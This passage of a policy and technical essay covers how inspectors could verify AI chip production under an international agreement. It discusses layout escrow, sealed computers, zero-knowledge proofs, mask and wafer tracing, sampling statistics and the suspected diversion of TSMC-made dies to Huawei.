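To make a sealed copy, inspectors would put the file on a drive, lock the drive in a container with tamper-evident seals, and leave it with the designer or the foundry. The foundry is usually the better host because it has the merged file with all the licensed blocks in place. Keeping the copy there adds little risk of theft, since the same file is already on the foundry's own computers. The danger is that the company or its government could refuse to let inspectors in, or report that a fire destroyed the copy. Inspectors would then know that something was wrong but would have lost the evidence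 of what it was.

The third arrangement uses a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. The designer encrypts the file with a key, k, and hides the key in a curve:

f(x) = k + ax + bx²

The numbers a and b are random, and the arithmetic wraps around at a large prime number. Each of the five key-holders gets one point on the curve. Any three points determine the curve, including its value at x = 0, which is the key. Two holders who pool their shares learn nothing about the key, because two points fit every possible key equally well. With n shares and a threshold of t, the arrangement survives n − t refusals and t − 1 thefts, so a threshold of three with five shares survives two refusals and two thefts. Raising the threshold to four would protect against three thefts, but two refusals would then make the file impossible to decrypt.

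Choosing who holds the five shares is harder than the mathematics. China might well regard the United States, Taiwan and the Netherlands as a single party with three shares. If Washington and Beijing each demanded a veto, each could keep its own companies' files closed, which are the files the other side most wants to open. Without a veto, a government has to accept that three outsiders can open its companies' designs whenever they agree.

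A designer could also encrypt a worthless file. To deter this, the key-holders could open a few deposits at random and check them against the commitments made at tape-out. They should reassemble a key only inside the computer that will examine the file, because anyone who sees the key can decrypt every copy of the file.

The parties could combine two of these arrangements, using the sealed copy for ordinary inspections and the encrypted one as a backup in case of refusal. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, which proposes a way to check what AI data centres compute, would not allow such a backup. Under its design, confidential data never leaves the monitored site, even encrypted, and a party that cannot produce data it has committed to fails the check. That rule is reasonable for a data centre that faces frequent checks. The case for a backup is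 stronger for chip layouts, because a factory that failed one check might already have made hundreds of thousands of processors, and other governments would badly want to know what they were.

### What nuclear and chemical inspectors accept

Governments already keep some design information at home under nuclear safeguards. The IAEA's standard agreement requires the agency to ask for only the minimum it needs. If a state considers some design information especially sensitive, inspectors must be prepared to examine it on the state's premises, and the state does not have to send a copy as long as inspectors can readily come back to it. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rule *Communication of information to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)* provides that licensees may themselves request that sensitive information they customarily keep confidential not be physically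 sent to the IAEA.

This is similar to keeping a sealed copy on site, and the agreement also covers what happens if a state refuses to cooperate. If the IAEA's board decides that an action by the state is essential and urgent, it can call on the state to take it without delay, even during a formal dispute between them. A state may object to particular inspectors, but if it keeps objecting and hampers inspections, the matter goes to the board. An AI agreement would need both provisions, because otherwise a company's lawyers could delay an inspection until the chips had shipped.

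The nuclear precedent has limits because chip inspectors would have no uranium or plutonium to measure. They would rely on design information far more than nuclear inspectors do, and would want to see more of it.

Baker points out that states have accepted a good deal of exposure in nuclear agreements. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, and governments let inspectors work physically close to secrets. But disclosing a chip design carries a risk that disclosing a base's location does not, because a rival could copy the design. Baker concludes that an AI treaty would need privacy-preserving ways to inspect hardware, and that people should develop them in advance.

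The Chemical Weapons Convention offers a more useful model. Any member can request a challenge inspection of a site in another member's territory, and the host cannot refuse. Rules on "managed access" let the host protect unrelated secrets. It can remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers and have inspectors pick a limited number of buildings at random. It can also restrict sample analysis to checking for chemicals on the treaty's lists or their breakdown products. But the host must make every reasonable effort to show that anything it keeps from inspectors is unrelated to the suspected violation.

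The rule on samples is the closest parallel to a program that reads a whole layout and reports a few facts. The instrument analyses everything in the sample, including a company's confidential recipe, but inspectors learn only about the listed chemicals. Checking chips is harder because an AI chip has no equivalent of a nerve agent's known molecular structure. Inspectors also have little experience of managed access under serious suspicion, since no government requested a challenge inspection in the Convention's first 25 years.

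The Convention's confidentiality annex governs how information is handled afterwards. Inspectors sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave the job. Each facility's agreement can provide for confidential information to stay on site. A special commission considers disputes between the organisation and a member state over leaks. But the organisation is not liable for leaks by its own staff, a term that owners of licensed circuits would probably reject.

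### Registers of chip layouts

The United States and China already collect chip layouts, but they do it to protect designers, who can stop others from copying a layout they have registered.

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Deposit of identifying material* requires an American applicant whose chip is already on the market to hand over four chips and a picture of every layer, magnified at least 20 times, and enough to show the basic circuitry. The chips can be defective if someone who took them apart could still see the design. The applicant may withhold up to two layers in every five as trade secrets, but must replace each with either a printout of the design data on microfilm or a similar format, or a picture with the sensitive parts blocked out and more visible than hidden. For a chip not yet on the market, the applicant may withhold any layer on similar terms. The deposits become government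 property, and the office keeps them for as long as the protection lasts.

The rules date from 1985, when people could still draw a chip. A print that showed a 20-nanometre wire as a tenth of a millimetre wide would need to magnify it 5,000 times, and at that scale one layer of the 24 × 30 millimetre specimen chip would cover 120 by 150 metres. The trade-secret allowance causes a more basic problem for verification, because if a designer blocked out much of the lowest metal layers, an examiner could not see how transistors join into gates.

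China's layout regulation protects a chip layout only after its owner registers it. The 2001 *Protection of Integrated Circuit Layout Designs Regulations Implementing Rules* let an applicant keep up to half of a chip's area confidential if the chip was not yet in commercial use. Drawings of the confidential area went into a separate pouch, which served as a small escrow system. Nobody could consult them except for an infringement case or an administrative proceeding.

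In August 2026 China published the first comprehensive revision of its layout regulation since 2001, to take effect on 15 October. Xinhua's *China issues revised regulation on protection of IC layout-designs* (2026) lists a declaration of originality among the new requirements. The regulation itself, the State Council's *集成电路布图设计保护条例* (2026), requires applicants to identify which areas of the layout are original and what functions they perform, and to show those areas clearly in the drawings. The public can ask to see paper copies, but only state bodies may consult the electronic files, for purposes such as litigation and administrative proceedings.

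Cui (2026) links the secrecy rule to the new drawings in *Latest Developments in China's Protection System for Layout-Designs of Integrated Circuits*. Most applicants file electronically, and clearer drawings made them worry about disclosure. The allowance for confidential areas may also change. China's intellectual-property office, CNIPA, invited comments on revised implementing rules until 3 September in its *Public Consultation on Supporting Rules and Normative Documents* (2026).

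The originality declaration ties an area of the layout to a stated function, which makes it closer to a tape-out declaration than anything in the American register. It also becomes part of the official record, which helps prevent owners from broadening their claims later, according to Li Shunde in China IP News' *China Strengthens Protection and Utilization of Layout-Designs of Integrated Circuits* (2026). But the declaration covers only what the applicant says is original. A designer could leave out a licensed array of multipliers, and CNIPA's preliminary examination looks only for obvious faults.

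Its penalties would also do little to deter a company hiding an AI chip, which never wanted the exclusive right that registration grants. China IP Law Update's *China's Revised Circuit Layout Design Regulations Cover Photonic and Quantum Integrated Circuits* (2026) explains that CNIPA can revoke a registration based on false information, and that the exclusive right then counts as never having existed. The company could also choose not to register, or it could wait, since China accepts applications until two years after a chip first goes into commercial use. Designs that touch on national security follow separate secrecy rules.

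An AI agreement could borrow China's closed electronic file, which a public office holds and opens only for listed purposes. The difficulty is that the office belongs to one of the parties.

### Running an agreed program in a sealed computer

Cankaya's system for data centres includes a secure room where computers examine confidential data and release only answers in an agreed format. The same arrangement could examine a layout:

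1. The inspectors and the company each install a computer in a shielded room on the foundry's premises, with no connection to the outside except the links described below. Both computers hold the agreed program.
2. The inspectors send in a declaration number through a data diode, a link that carries signals in one direction only.
3. The foundry loads the layout file. Both computers check it against the commitment and stop if it does not match.
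4. Both computers run the program and compare their answers. If the answers differ, nothing leaves the room and the two sides investigate.
5. If the answers agree, they leave through a relay that the company controls. The relay turns the light signal into an electrical one and back again, and sends it at a time of the company's choosing. This removes any message hidden in the light or its timing.
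6. A splitter in the optical fibre returns a copy to the inspectors' computer, which confirms that the relay changed nothing.
7. The company wipes or destroys the computers' memory.

Applied to the specimen chip, the program might release these answers:

| Question | Illustrative answer | Most it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Die area, to the nearest 10 mm² | 720 mm² | 7 bits |
| Transistors, to the nearest 10 billion | 110 billion | 5 bits |
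| Interfaces for high-bandwidth memory | 6 | 4 bits |
| 8-bit multipliers, to the nearest power of two | About 1 million | 5 bits |
| Similarity to another registered design, in four bands | Under 25 percent | 2 bits |

The program would read die area from the outline of the layout and estimate the transistor count by counting the places where a gate crosses active silicon. The result here is lower than the declared 144 billion, which assumes a fully packed die. Memory interfaces are easy to find because each memory stack needs at least 1,024 data connections, packed into a dense block. To measure similarity, the program would compare the two designs region by region and calculate the share of regions that match. The multipliers take the most work because the program must first recover the circuit from the shapes in the layout.

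This method suits layouts better than AI workloads in one respect. Layout coordinates are whole numbers, so two computers that haven't been tampered with should produce identical answers. When two kinds of processor run the same AI model, tiny rounding differences can build up, and anyone comparing the results has to account for them.

### Who checks the program and the machines

Experts from both governments would have to read the program's source code, and each side would compile its own copy. The leading commercial layout tools come mostly from American companies that keep their code secret, so China would be unlikely to accept them. Open-source tools would be a better starting point. Both sides should then test the program on layouts they know well, including some that their own engineers designed to fool it.

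The program also needs a map from the foundry showing which layers hold gates, wires and contacts. A foundry could supply a false map to hide a circuit, but the program would then find wires that led nowhere and gates with no inputs. A high rate of such errors should count as a failed inspection.

Cankaya advises against building a single computer that both sides trust. Nuclear researchers have worked on mutually trusted electronics for three decades and, Cankaya writes, "failed at anything more complex than extremely minimal ASICs" (very simple custom chips). One reason is that an attacker can sabotage a chip by altering the impurities in its silicon. This leaves the layout unchanged and is nearly impossible to see, even with an electron microscope. With two computers, each side needs to trust only its own. Both sides must still inspect the splitters and diodes, but these are simple optical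 parts, and the simplest splitter is two glass fibres fused together.

The company still has to let the inspectors' computer read the entire layout. That computer should never leave the building, because it could carry out a hidden copy of the design. Cankaya expects a data-centre system to screen millions of workloads a day, so it has to reuse its machines. A chip verifier might open only a few dozen files a year and could afford to shred the computers each time, since even a costly server costs far less than a mask set worth tens of millions of dollars.

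### What short answers give away

A bit is the information in one yes-or-no answer. The five answers in the table together contain at most 23 bits, and several only confirm what the designer has already declared. A 100-gigabyte layout file contains 800 billion bits. After 1,000 such inspections, the inspectors would have less than three kilobytes of information, so they could never copy a design from these answers.

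Inspectors could still learn something valuable if they could choose the questions. Ten yes-or-no questions, each halving the remaining range, can identify one number among 1,024, such as the width of an array that a company regards as its best idea. Similarity scores are riskier. If inspectors could submit any layout for comparison and receive an exact score, they could change one small region at a time, keep each change that raised the score, and slowly reconstruct the secret design.

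The agreement should therefore set the questions in advance and allow comparisons only with designs already on the register. Rounding the answers and limiting the number of runs per design also help. Runs of any later version of the program should count toward the same limit, because inspectors could otherwise learn more by asking for small updates.

Failures can also leak information. One of the computers could be rigged to give a wrong answer when the layout contained a particular feature, so that the two computers disagreed and no answer came out. Cankaya notes that each such failure can leak one bit. The two sides would have to agree on how many failures to tolerate before treating them as deliberate. A handful a year would leak very little, but one bit is enough to reveal whether a chip contains a circuit that a rival suspects is there.

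### Replacing the sealed computer with a proof

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing why. With one, the company could run the program on its own computers and send the verifier the answer and a proof that it was correct. The proof would have to establish two facts about a secret file F and a secret random number r:

- C = H(r, F), where C is the commitment registered at tape-out
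- P(F) = y, where P is the agreed program and y is the answer

Without the first fact, the company could run the program on a different file, and without the second, it could invent the answer. The verifier would see only C, P and y, so no foreign computer would read the layout.

The obstacle is that producing the proof can take vastly more computing than running the program. Photographs are a useful comparison because they are also large files that someone has signed or committed to. *VerITAS* (Datta, Chen and Boneh, 2024) proves that an edited photograph came from a signed original through permitted edits only. When the signer had a powerful computer, producing the proof for a 90-megabyte image took just over three minutes and cost about 13 cents in rented computing. Checking the proof took less than a second.

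If time and cost grew in proportion to file size, a 100-gigabyte layout would take about two and a half days and $150. That would be affordable, but these are minimum figures. Photo edits such as cropping and blurring apply simple arithmetic to a regular grid of pixels, whereas a program recovering a circuit must work out which of many billions of shapes touch, then follow wires across the whole die. The prover would also have to split the file into more than a thousand pieces of the size tested and prove that they fit together.

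Proofs about small regions are more feasible. If the designer divides the layout into 128 columns and 128 rows, as in the hash-tree example, each region of a 100-gigabyte file holds about six megabytes across all its layers, much less than the photograph. The verifier could pick regions at random and ask for a proof that each contains no large group of multipliers. If multipliers covered a fifth of the die, the probability that at least one of 16 random regions contained them would be 1 − 0.8¹⁶, or about 97 percent.

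Cankaya treats zero-knowledge proofs as a possible later replacement for the secure room, "if and when they mature". The first whole-chip proofs would probably cover die area and memory interfaces, where the geometry is simple. A proof also would not fix a badly designed program. If P overlooks an unusual kind of multiplier, the company can produce a valid proof that P found none, even though the chip contains one.

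### How much of a chip's function the shapes reveal

An examiner recovers a circuit in stages, from shapes to transistors, then to gates, and then to larger units such as adders and memories. Chip companies do the early stages in every final check. Grouping the gates into units is harder, because design software scatters and merges the gates to save space.

A chip is much easier to inspect when the inspector knows what to look for. In *Reverse-Engineering a Cryptographic RFID Tag* (2008), Nohl and colleagues looked for the secret cipher in a widely used contactless card. The chip had thousands of gates but only about 70 types. They found the cipher without trying to understand the whole chip, by searching for a row of storage cells long enough to hold a key and for XOR gates, which ciphers use heavily and ordinary control circuits rarely need.

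Software can also learn to recognise units. In *GNN-RE* (2021), Alrahis and colleagues trained a neural network on circuits whose structure they knew. On test circuits, it assigned an average of about 99 percent of gates to the right kind of unit, such as an adder or multiplier. Those circuits were tiny compared with a modern processor, and the network worked from clean netlists. Both results predate today's AI agents, which should make this work considerably faster.

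AI processors repeat the same circuits many times, which helps the examiner. The specimen chip performs 2,000 trillion multiply-accumulate operations a second. At two billion clock ticks a second, that takes a million multipliers working at once. Even if each multiplier and its adder used only 3,000 transistors, the million near-identical copies would contain three billion transistors, a small share of the chip. An examiner who identified one copy could search for the rest.

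Clock speed is less certain. If a chip with a million multipliers might run at one to three billion cycles per second, its peak is between 1,000 and 3,000 trillion operations per second. The foundry's electrical models might narrow this range.

A chip's purpose is the hardest thing to determine from its layout. Graphics processors, radio equipment and scientific computers all multiply large arrays of numbers, and some chips do several of these jobs depending on their software. Inspectors can establish from the layout that a chip is able to run large AI models quickly, but they need sales records and data-centre inspections to find out whether its owner bought it for that.

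## Checking that masks and chips match the registered file

A sealed computer could correctly answer every question about a layout that the foundry never used. British inspectors had a similar problem with software from Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment. In 2010 Huawei opened an evaluation centre in Banbury, where staff with British security clearances read the source code of its products. In March 2019 the board overseeing the work, led by the government's National Cyber Security Centre, reported that it still could not be confident that the software in Britain's networks was built from the source code the staff had read.

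Network equipment runs software compiled from source code. Inspectors can check that a product's software came from the source code they reviewed by repeating the build and comparing the results. But the result also depends on the versions and settings of the build tools, and Huawei controlled its build process too loosely for the centre to repeat it reliably. The British authorities blamed poor engineering, not interference by the Chinese state. Even so, inspectors with years of access to the source code could not confirm that the products in use were built from it.

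An escrowed layout is to a chip what source code is to running software. A foundry should therefore record every tool version and recipe it uses between the layout and the masks, so that an examiner can repeat those steps. The examiner can repeat them only as far as the mask data. An inspector can copy the software out of a router and compare it bit by bit, but can only measure a chip. To connect a registered file to a finished processor, inspectors have to follow it into mask data, onto masks, onto wafers, into individual dies and finally into packages.

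### From the file to the mask

Converting the registered file into the data that drives the mask writer is the easiest step to check, because both are files. The foundry or mask shop controls the conversion and could add circuits during it or swap the file afterwards. Because the conversion also makes legitimate corrections, an examiner would rerun the recorded recipe on a few regions and compare the results with the committed mask data.

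Mask makers already check finished masks with die-to-database inspection. A machine compares the pattern on the mask with its design data and treats any difference as a defect (Lasertec, *MATRICS X712 Series*). Die-to-die inspection instead compares neighbouring copies of a chip on the same mask. It can find a scratch on one copy but would miss a circuit added to every copy.

A verifier therefore needs the database method. The maker of a very large processor needs it too, because a die near the size limit fills the mask and leaves no second die to compare it with. *Die-to-database inspections of optical patterned masks* (2023) notes that the method works whether a mask holds one die or several. The method requires a machine that can resolve the pattern, computers to prepare the mask data, and software to separate real defects from background variation.

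The inspection machine has to predict what the design should look like through its own optics, which gets harder as patterns shrink. For masks used with the newest extreme-ultraviolet printing machines, Todoroki, Hanamoto and colleagues (2024), in *Actinic patterned mask die-to-database inspection for High-NA EUV lithography*, use machine learning to generate the reference image, which reduces the effect of rough edges. A verifier would want to test whether the model also hides real differences. The risk is mainly that it would hide small changes, since an undeclared array of multipliers would be far larger than any roughness.

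The mask shop controls the inspection machine and the data loaded into it, so it could compare an undeclared mask with undeclared data and truthfully report no defects. Inspectors should therefore check the data against the commitment, load it themselves, and watch the scan. The mask maker's usual certificate can't replace this check. *Method and apparatus for tracking reticle history* (Haskins and Xia, 2007), a patent assigned to the chipmaker AMD, describes certificates that cover only the features designers selected for verification.

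Lasertec also markets its machines to fabs, for checking masks on arrival and at intervals afterwards. KLA's *Reticle Manufacturing* describes machines that compare masks for 7- and 5-nanometre chips with the design database. An inspector could pick a mask from a fab's store without notice and test it on such a machine.

Inspection leaves the mask intact, and one mask prints thousands of wafers. If the specimen chip needs 60 masks, checking those 60 could be enough to verify all 5,000 wafers in the order, provided the fab used no other masks.

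### From the mask to the wafer

Each mask carries an identifier that the printing machine, called a scanner, reads automatically. An ASML manual for older scanners specifies a bar code of up to 12 characters, with options for 24 characters or a QR code about four millimetres wide. The user chooses the characters, so a second mask with a different pattern could carry the same code, and the scanner would accept it as the original.

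A manufacturing execution system, the software that runs a fab, assigns wafers to machines and records what happens to each wafer. The database that Haskins and Xia describe links each mask to the wafers it printed, the machine that used it and the machine's settings. With such records, a verifier could trace a wafer back through every mask that shaped it. The specimen order's 5,000 wafers make 200 lots of the usual 25. Each lot should have at least one log entry for each of the 60 masks, which makes at least 12,000 entries for the order.

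The fab owns this log and can edit it. Cankaya warns that an employee helping smugglers might alter production records, and a fab acting for its government could do so more easily. It could print a hidden lot with undeclared masks and log it as a declared product.

The extra masks might not look suspicious, because fabs have good reasons to keep duplicates. *Duplicate Reticles Management System* (Kyaw, Taylor and Fakhoury, 2023) describes how the chipmaker GlobalFoundries uses them to print several lots at once and to continue production if a mask is damaged. The company's software assigns each duplicate to half of the scanners and blocks it on the other half. Similar software could block any mask without a declaration number, but the fab's own staff could lift the block.

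A verifier could ask the fab to commit to each day's log before the verifier chooses which lots to examine. This would prevent the fab from rewriting an old entry to match a chip that inspectors had found. Inspectors could attach tamper-evident tags to the masks they had checked and install their own reader where masks enter the scanner. To hide a lot from that reader, the fab would have to get dozens of undeclared masks past it, one for each printed layer. Inspectors could also compare the log with deliveries of blank wafers and shipments of finished ones.

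### From the wafer to the package

Before the fab cuts up a wafer, a test machine burns an identifier into each die by permanently changing tiny fuses. The identifier typically encodes the lot, the wafer number and the die's coordinates on that wafer. According to Cankaya, an inspector can read it through test pins on the circuit board, without opening the package. Someone could corrupt the identifier by blowing more fuses, but changing it to a chosen value would require exposing the die and rebuilding its circuitry with a focused ion beam.

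This protects the identifier better against smugglers than against the fab, which controls what the test machine writes. A fab could give hidden chips the same identifiers as declared ones. Two chips with the same identifier would be strong evidence of fraud, but inspectors might not find both, because one could be in a secret data centre. If the fab invented identifiers instead, their lot numbers would be missing from the log. It also could not safely invent extra positions on real wafers, because a wafer has room for at most 98 specimen dies.

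An inspector can use the identifier to find the wafer a die came from, but then needs the fab's log to find the masks that printed the die. A declaration number drawn in the layout would connect the die to its masks more directly, because a mask would print the number on the die.

Fingerprinting could make copied identifiers easier to detect. SEMI's *Stopping Counterfeits with Physics* (2026) describes identifying a chip by its natural manufacturing variations. If inspectors recorded these variations at wafer test, a hidden chip with a copied number would have the wrong fingerprint. Inspectors would have to attend the test or bring their own equipment, because a dishonest fab could supply false measurements.

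A fab could also cheat by marking good dies as defective and diverting them. A wafer map records each die's position and test result so that the packaging house knows which dies to use. Siemens' *Why traceability matters* (2026) lists "bin editing" among the features of the company's fab software, where bins are the grades that dies receive in testing. The feature has ordinary uses, but a fab could also use it to falsify results. If 70 percent of the specimen dies worked and the fab reported 60 percent, it could hide about 49,000 processors over 5,000 wafers. To prevent this, inspectors would have to count the rejects and see them destroyed.

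The packaging house controls the record of which dies went into which package, and it could omit packages or list the wrong dies. An inspector can test this record by reading the identifier of each die in finished processors. If a die marked as scrap turned up in a working processor, the wafer map would be false. Cankaya cites a 2019 proposal by Zhang and Guin in which each company signs the identifier when it passes the chip on.

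All these records come from the companies that the verifier is checking. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) suggests that a realistic aim when dealing with states is to make tampering detectable through inspections, chip cross-sections or inconsistencies in registers. A government that controlled the fab, the mask shop and the packaging house could make their records agree. Inspectors would then need evidence from the chips themselves.

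### Comparing a chip with its layout

In the 2023 paper *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, Puschner, Moos and colleagues tested how well microscope images reveal differences between a chip and its layout file. They used four chips, made on 90-, 65-, 40- and 28-nanometre processes, for which they had the original files. According to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*, they could not add circuits to finished chips, so Moos altered the files instead. The other researchers then looked for the differences without knowing what or where they were.

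Each file had ten alterations at random positions. In four places, the chip contained a logic cell where the altered file showed only filler, as if someone had added a circuit during manufacture. In the other six, the chip and the file had different logic cells.

The team milled and etched away the silicon from the back of each chip to expose the lowest layer, which contains the cells. A scanning electron microscope took several thousand images, and software joined them and aligned them with the layout. To find added cells, the software looked for vertical contacts where the file showed filler. To find replacements, it compared each cell with another that had the same label.

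The software found 37 of the 40 alterations. It caught all 16 added cells, with 21 false alarms, but missed three of the six replacements on the 28-nanometre chip. At that size, a speck of dust or a hair can hide a whole row of cells.

Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, later reanalysed the same images. Their software builds a model of each cell type by combining the contact positions from up to 50 examples. It then checks whether a different type fits a cell better than the one on its label. This method found every replacement, but it had trouble with bright spots in the 65-nanometre images:

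| Process | Logic and filler cells | Replacements found by Puschner and colleagues | False alarms | Replacements found by Dorschel and colleagues | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 6 of 6 | 30 |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 6 of 6 | More than 5,000 |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 6 of 6 | 11 | 6 of 6 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 3 of 6 | 343 | 6 of 6 | 91 |

The perfect score depended partly on which cells Moos happened to replace. Dorschel and colleagues found five pairs of cells in the 28-nanometre library that do different jobs but have identical contact patterns, so sharper images of the same kind would not tell them apart. Most of the pairs are opposites, such as a buffer, which passes a signal on unchanged, and an inverter, which reverses it.

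The team showed the danger by altering the layout of a small processor, where swapping two 28-nanometre cells gave every program access to protected functions. The researchers expect lookalikes to become more common on smaller processes. Designers can avoid them with little effect on the design, since excluding the five pairs changed the area, timing and power of the 28-nanometre design by less than 0.05 percent each.

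Such small swaps matter most to an AI agreement if they can switch on dormant circuits. A company could register a chip whose multipliers appeared permanently disabled, then have the foundry enable them by replacing a buffer with an inverter. But the registered file would still contain the multipliers, and an examiner who found a million idle ones would have reason to ask about them. Mask inspection could also reveal the swap, because two cells with different functions must differ on at least one layer.

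A foundry that printed an AI processor in place of a registered network switch would be much easier to catch. The cells would differ across almost the whole die, so inspectors could detect the substitution from imperfect images of a small area.

### Smaller processes and the cost of imaging

Public research lags far behind the processes used for leading AI chips. *SoK* (Karadağ, Klix and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 187 papers on recovering and analysing circuits from hardware. Only four dealt with chips whose transistors have raised fins, the type TSMC uses in its 3-nanometre processes, and none dealt with gate-all-around transistors, which TSMC introduced at 2 nanometres. The review concludes that current processes "cannot be properly verified".

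That judgement may be too pessimistic for a system with escrow. Much of this research tries to recover an unknown circuit from images, whereas an inspector with the registered layout only has to decide whether an image matches it. Government and commercial laboratories may also have better methods than they publish, but an agreement could not rely on these because each side would need to see the method work. Published work can also be hard to confirm. Of 30 sets of tools and data that Karadağ and colleagues tested, only seven reproduced their papers' key results.

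Preparing and imaging samples takes skilled staff and equipment worth millions of dollars. Laboratories often begin by cutting through one chip to measure its layers, which destroys it. They then remove the layers from another chip. A mistake at this stage can permanently erase part of the circuit, so a perfect result requires several copies of the chip. Software trained to recognise shapes on one chip often performs poorly on another, and people still have to correct its output.

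Puschner and colleagues spent about 36 hours imaging 0.96 square millimetres of the 28-nanometre chip. At that rate, imaging the lowest layer of the 720-square-millimetre specimen die would take one microscope about 27,000 hours, or three years, and cost roughly $2.7 million at an assumed $100 an hour. Smaller features need finer images, and following the wires would mean imaging the metal layers too. However, Ruhr University Bochum notes that microscopes designed for imaging chips exist, and these should be faster.

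Inspectors can save most of this time by imaging only some regions. Sixteen random regions of the size used in the earlier hash-tree example cover 0.7 square millimetres in total, which would take about 26 hours to image at the same rate. Inspectors should choose the regions only after they have the chip, so the foundry cannot know in advance which ones have to match.

Examining wafers during production may be cheaper still. Haskins and Xia list scanning electron microscopes among a fab's ordinary measuring tools. An inspector could stop a lot just after the fab had formed a chosen layer, then compare a few regions with the registered file before other layers covered them. This would not require dismantling a chip. However, the fab's own microscope could display stored images of a different wafer, so inspectors would need to bring their own or test the fab's with a sample they had prepared.

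X-rays can image a finished chip without destroying it. According to Dorschel and colleagues, the methods with enough resolution have so far needed a synchrotron, a large particle accelerator, so X-ray imaging would suit a few disputed chips better than routine inspections.

### How many wafers to sample

Inspectors can examine only a small share of a fab's output. Suppose a share p of its wafers comes from undeclared masks. The chance that one random wafer is legitimate is 1 − p, and the chance that n random wafers all are is (1 − p)ⁿ. The sample therefore includes at least one undeclared wafer with probability:

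1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1 percent of wafers don't match the registered file, a random sample of 300 has a probability of 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 percent, of including at least one of them. For the same probability, inspectors would need to sample 59 wafers if 5 percent didn't match and 2,995 if 0.1 percent didn't.

A violation involving only 1 percent of an order's wafers can still be serious. Fifty of the specimen order's 5,000 wafers could hold up to 4,900 processors, or about 9,900 H100-equivalents, far above the draft treaty's monitoring threshold of 16.

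The formula assumes that inspectors always recognise an undeclared wafer. If they recognise one with probability d, the chance of catching at least one becomes 1 − (1 − pd)ⁿ. If 1 percent of wafers are undeclared and inspectors recognise half of those they check, the chance with 300 wafers falls to about 78 percent. Inspectors would need to check about 600 wafers to get back to 95 percent.

If inspectors wrongly flagged one legitimate wafer in 100, a sample of 300 would produce about three false alarms. Inspectors could check a second die from each flagged wafer before reporting a violation. This would catch errors caused by dust or poor preparation, but not a flaw in the comparison method that affected every die of that design.

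Wafers move through a fab in lots, so wafers from the same lot are not independent samples. If a fab prints undeclared chips in whole lots, 300 wafers drawn from 12 complete lots provide only 12 independent draws. If 1 percent of wafers carry undeclared chips, the chance of catching at least one falls from 95 percent with 300 independent draws to about 11 percent with 12. Inspectors should therefore take one wafer from each of many lots.

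Examining 300 dies for 26 hours each would take about 7,800 hours, or roughly a month on ten microscopes running continuously. A faster plan would use an optical microscope to check the die size, main blocks and printed declaration number on all 300, then use electron microscopes on a randomly chosen few. A fab that copied those features would pass the optical check, so the chance of catching it would depend on the dies chosen for electron microscopy.

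Chip sampling and mask inspection work better together. Mask inspection can cover a whole design, but only on the masks that the fab presents. Chip sampling examines only a small part of each die, but it can catch wafers made with hidden masks. Ilhan and colleagues similarly conclude that no single technique gives enough protection, and they recommend several layers of checks.

These calculations don't help if the undeclared wafers are missing from the pool that inspectors sample. A fab could run them between visits, leave them off the list of lots or move them to another building. Inspectors could reduce this risk by arriving without notice and choosing wafers at the scanners, which every lot must pass through repeatedly. The fab would commit to its list of current lots before both sides generated the random numbers for the draw. Any unlisted lot on the factory floor would then be evidence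 of a violation, whatever chips it contained.

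## False labels: registering an AI chip as something else

A registration may be false even if every wafer matches its registered file. A company could name the wrong designer, call an AI processor a network switch or understate what a chip can do. The best-known suspected case emerged in October 2024, after a research firm took apart a Huawei AI processor.

### Sophgo, Huawei and TSMC

The United States put Huawei on a trade restriction list in 2019, and TSMC says it has not supplied Huawei since mid-September 2020. But TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes products apart to study their chips, found a TSMC-made die inside the Ascend 910B, then Huawei's most advanced AI accelerator. TechInsights told TSMC before publishing, and TSMC notified the US Commerce Department, according to the Taipei Times (2024).

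TSMC also stopped shipments to a customer. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that the customer was Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer with ties to the cryptocurrency-mining company Bitmain. They said Sophgo had ordered chips that matched the one in Huawei's processor. Reuters could not determine how the chip got into the processor (Reuters, carried by the Taipei Times, 2024).

Lennart Heim, a researcher at the think tank RAND, estimated that TSMC made nearly three million chips matching Sophgo's design and that they probably ended up with Huawei (Claims Journal, *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say*, 2025). The US House Select Committee on China (2026) says the wafers were worth roughly $500 million and were exported in 2023 and 2024. The two estimates imply a price of about $170 per die. TechInsights later found TSMC dies in several samples of the newer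 Ascend 910C too (Bloomberg Government, *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips*, 2025).

Both Chinese companies deny breaking the rules. Sophgo said it had never had a business relationship with Huawei and had given TSMC a detailed report to prove it. Huawei said it had not produced chips through TSMC since the United States tightened its rules in 2020, and that it "has never launched the 910B chip". The chip was on the market, though perhaps without a formal launch. The Taipei Times cites a research firm's finding that the search company Baidu ordered more than 1,000 in 2023.

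The physical finding is the strongest evidence. TSMC disclosed in its annual report that one type of chip it made for a customer "might have been diverted to a restricted entity", according to Wccftech's *TSMC Confirms It Notified US About Shipping Chip To Banned Company*. Public reports naming Sophgo as that customer rely largely on unnamed sources, though in January 2025 the US government put Sophgo on the same trade list as Huawei. A letter from the House Select Committee on China calls Sophgo a front company for Huawei, but cites only an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis for this. It is also unclear what Sophgo told TSMC about the chip's purpose and speed, so the label may have been false in more than one way.

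Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more. US rules allow a fine of up to twice the value of the transactions, which for $500 million of wafers would be $1 billion. The Commerce Department usually starts such a case by sending the company a proposed charging letter, which gives it 30 days to respond. The department had taken no public action at the time of the report. TSMC said it was committed to complying with the law and was cooperating with the department.

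In August 2026 the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, still described the $1 billion penalty as "potential", and no charge or settlement appears to have become public since. The investigation may be continuing without public comment. In a statement about another case, the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) said they do not typically comment on ongoing investigations.

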